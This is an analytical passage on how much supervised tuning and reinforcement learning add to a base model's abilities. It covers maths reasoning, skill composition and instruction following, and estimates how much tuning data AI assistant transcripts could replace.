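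One result appears to support the hypothesis. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on eight incorrect three-line sums, then applied reinforcement learning on thousands of maths problems. The model reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when the first step used thousands of correct solutions and 35% when they skipped that step. The eight incorrect sums can only have taught the model a layout. But starting with eight correct sums led to just 60.9%, so part of the lead over correct solutions may be luck. Reinforcement learning on thousands of problems could also have taught the model new reasoning, as well as drawing out reasoning it already had.

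*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the answer to this dispute depends on the base model. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, training can make that solution more common. If it has the component skills but never combines them, training has to teach the combination, and reinforcement learning may fail because the model never produces a success to reward. If it lacks the skills, it needs more data first. In small synthetic tests, models that had mastered every component skill still did not improve until training included some examples of the complete solution.

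The same distinction applies to instruction following. To write a 150-word letter of complaint that never mentions money, a model must know how such letters are written, keep to a length and leave something out. Human writing could teach a model each of these skills without showing them together in answer to a request, while AI assistant transcripts contain many such combinations. Researchers could check this by sampling a hundred responses to the request from a base model trained without those transcripts. If a few responses meet every condition, tuning only has to make them more common.

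Instruction following does seem closer to style than maths reasoning is. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the token comparison that Lin and colleagues had used. The next-word predictions of a base model and its instruction-tuned version differed less often as an answer went on, but the differences between a large reasoning model and small models without reasoning training levelled off at around 30% of words. Size doesn't seem to be the main reason, since a small reasoning model's predictions agreed with the large one's throughout.

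These findings allow a rough guess at how much tuning data transcripts might replace. If transcripts teach mainly format, they replace roughly the first 100 tuning examples, which come to 225,000 bits, or 28 kilobytes, at LIMA's average length and 3 bits per token. Olmo 3 needed 3 megabytes, about a hundred times as much, for its best IFEval score. If transcripts also teach models to satisfy several constraints at once, they could save a clean model much of that.
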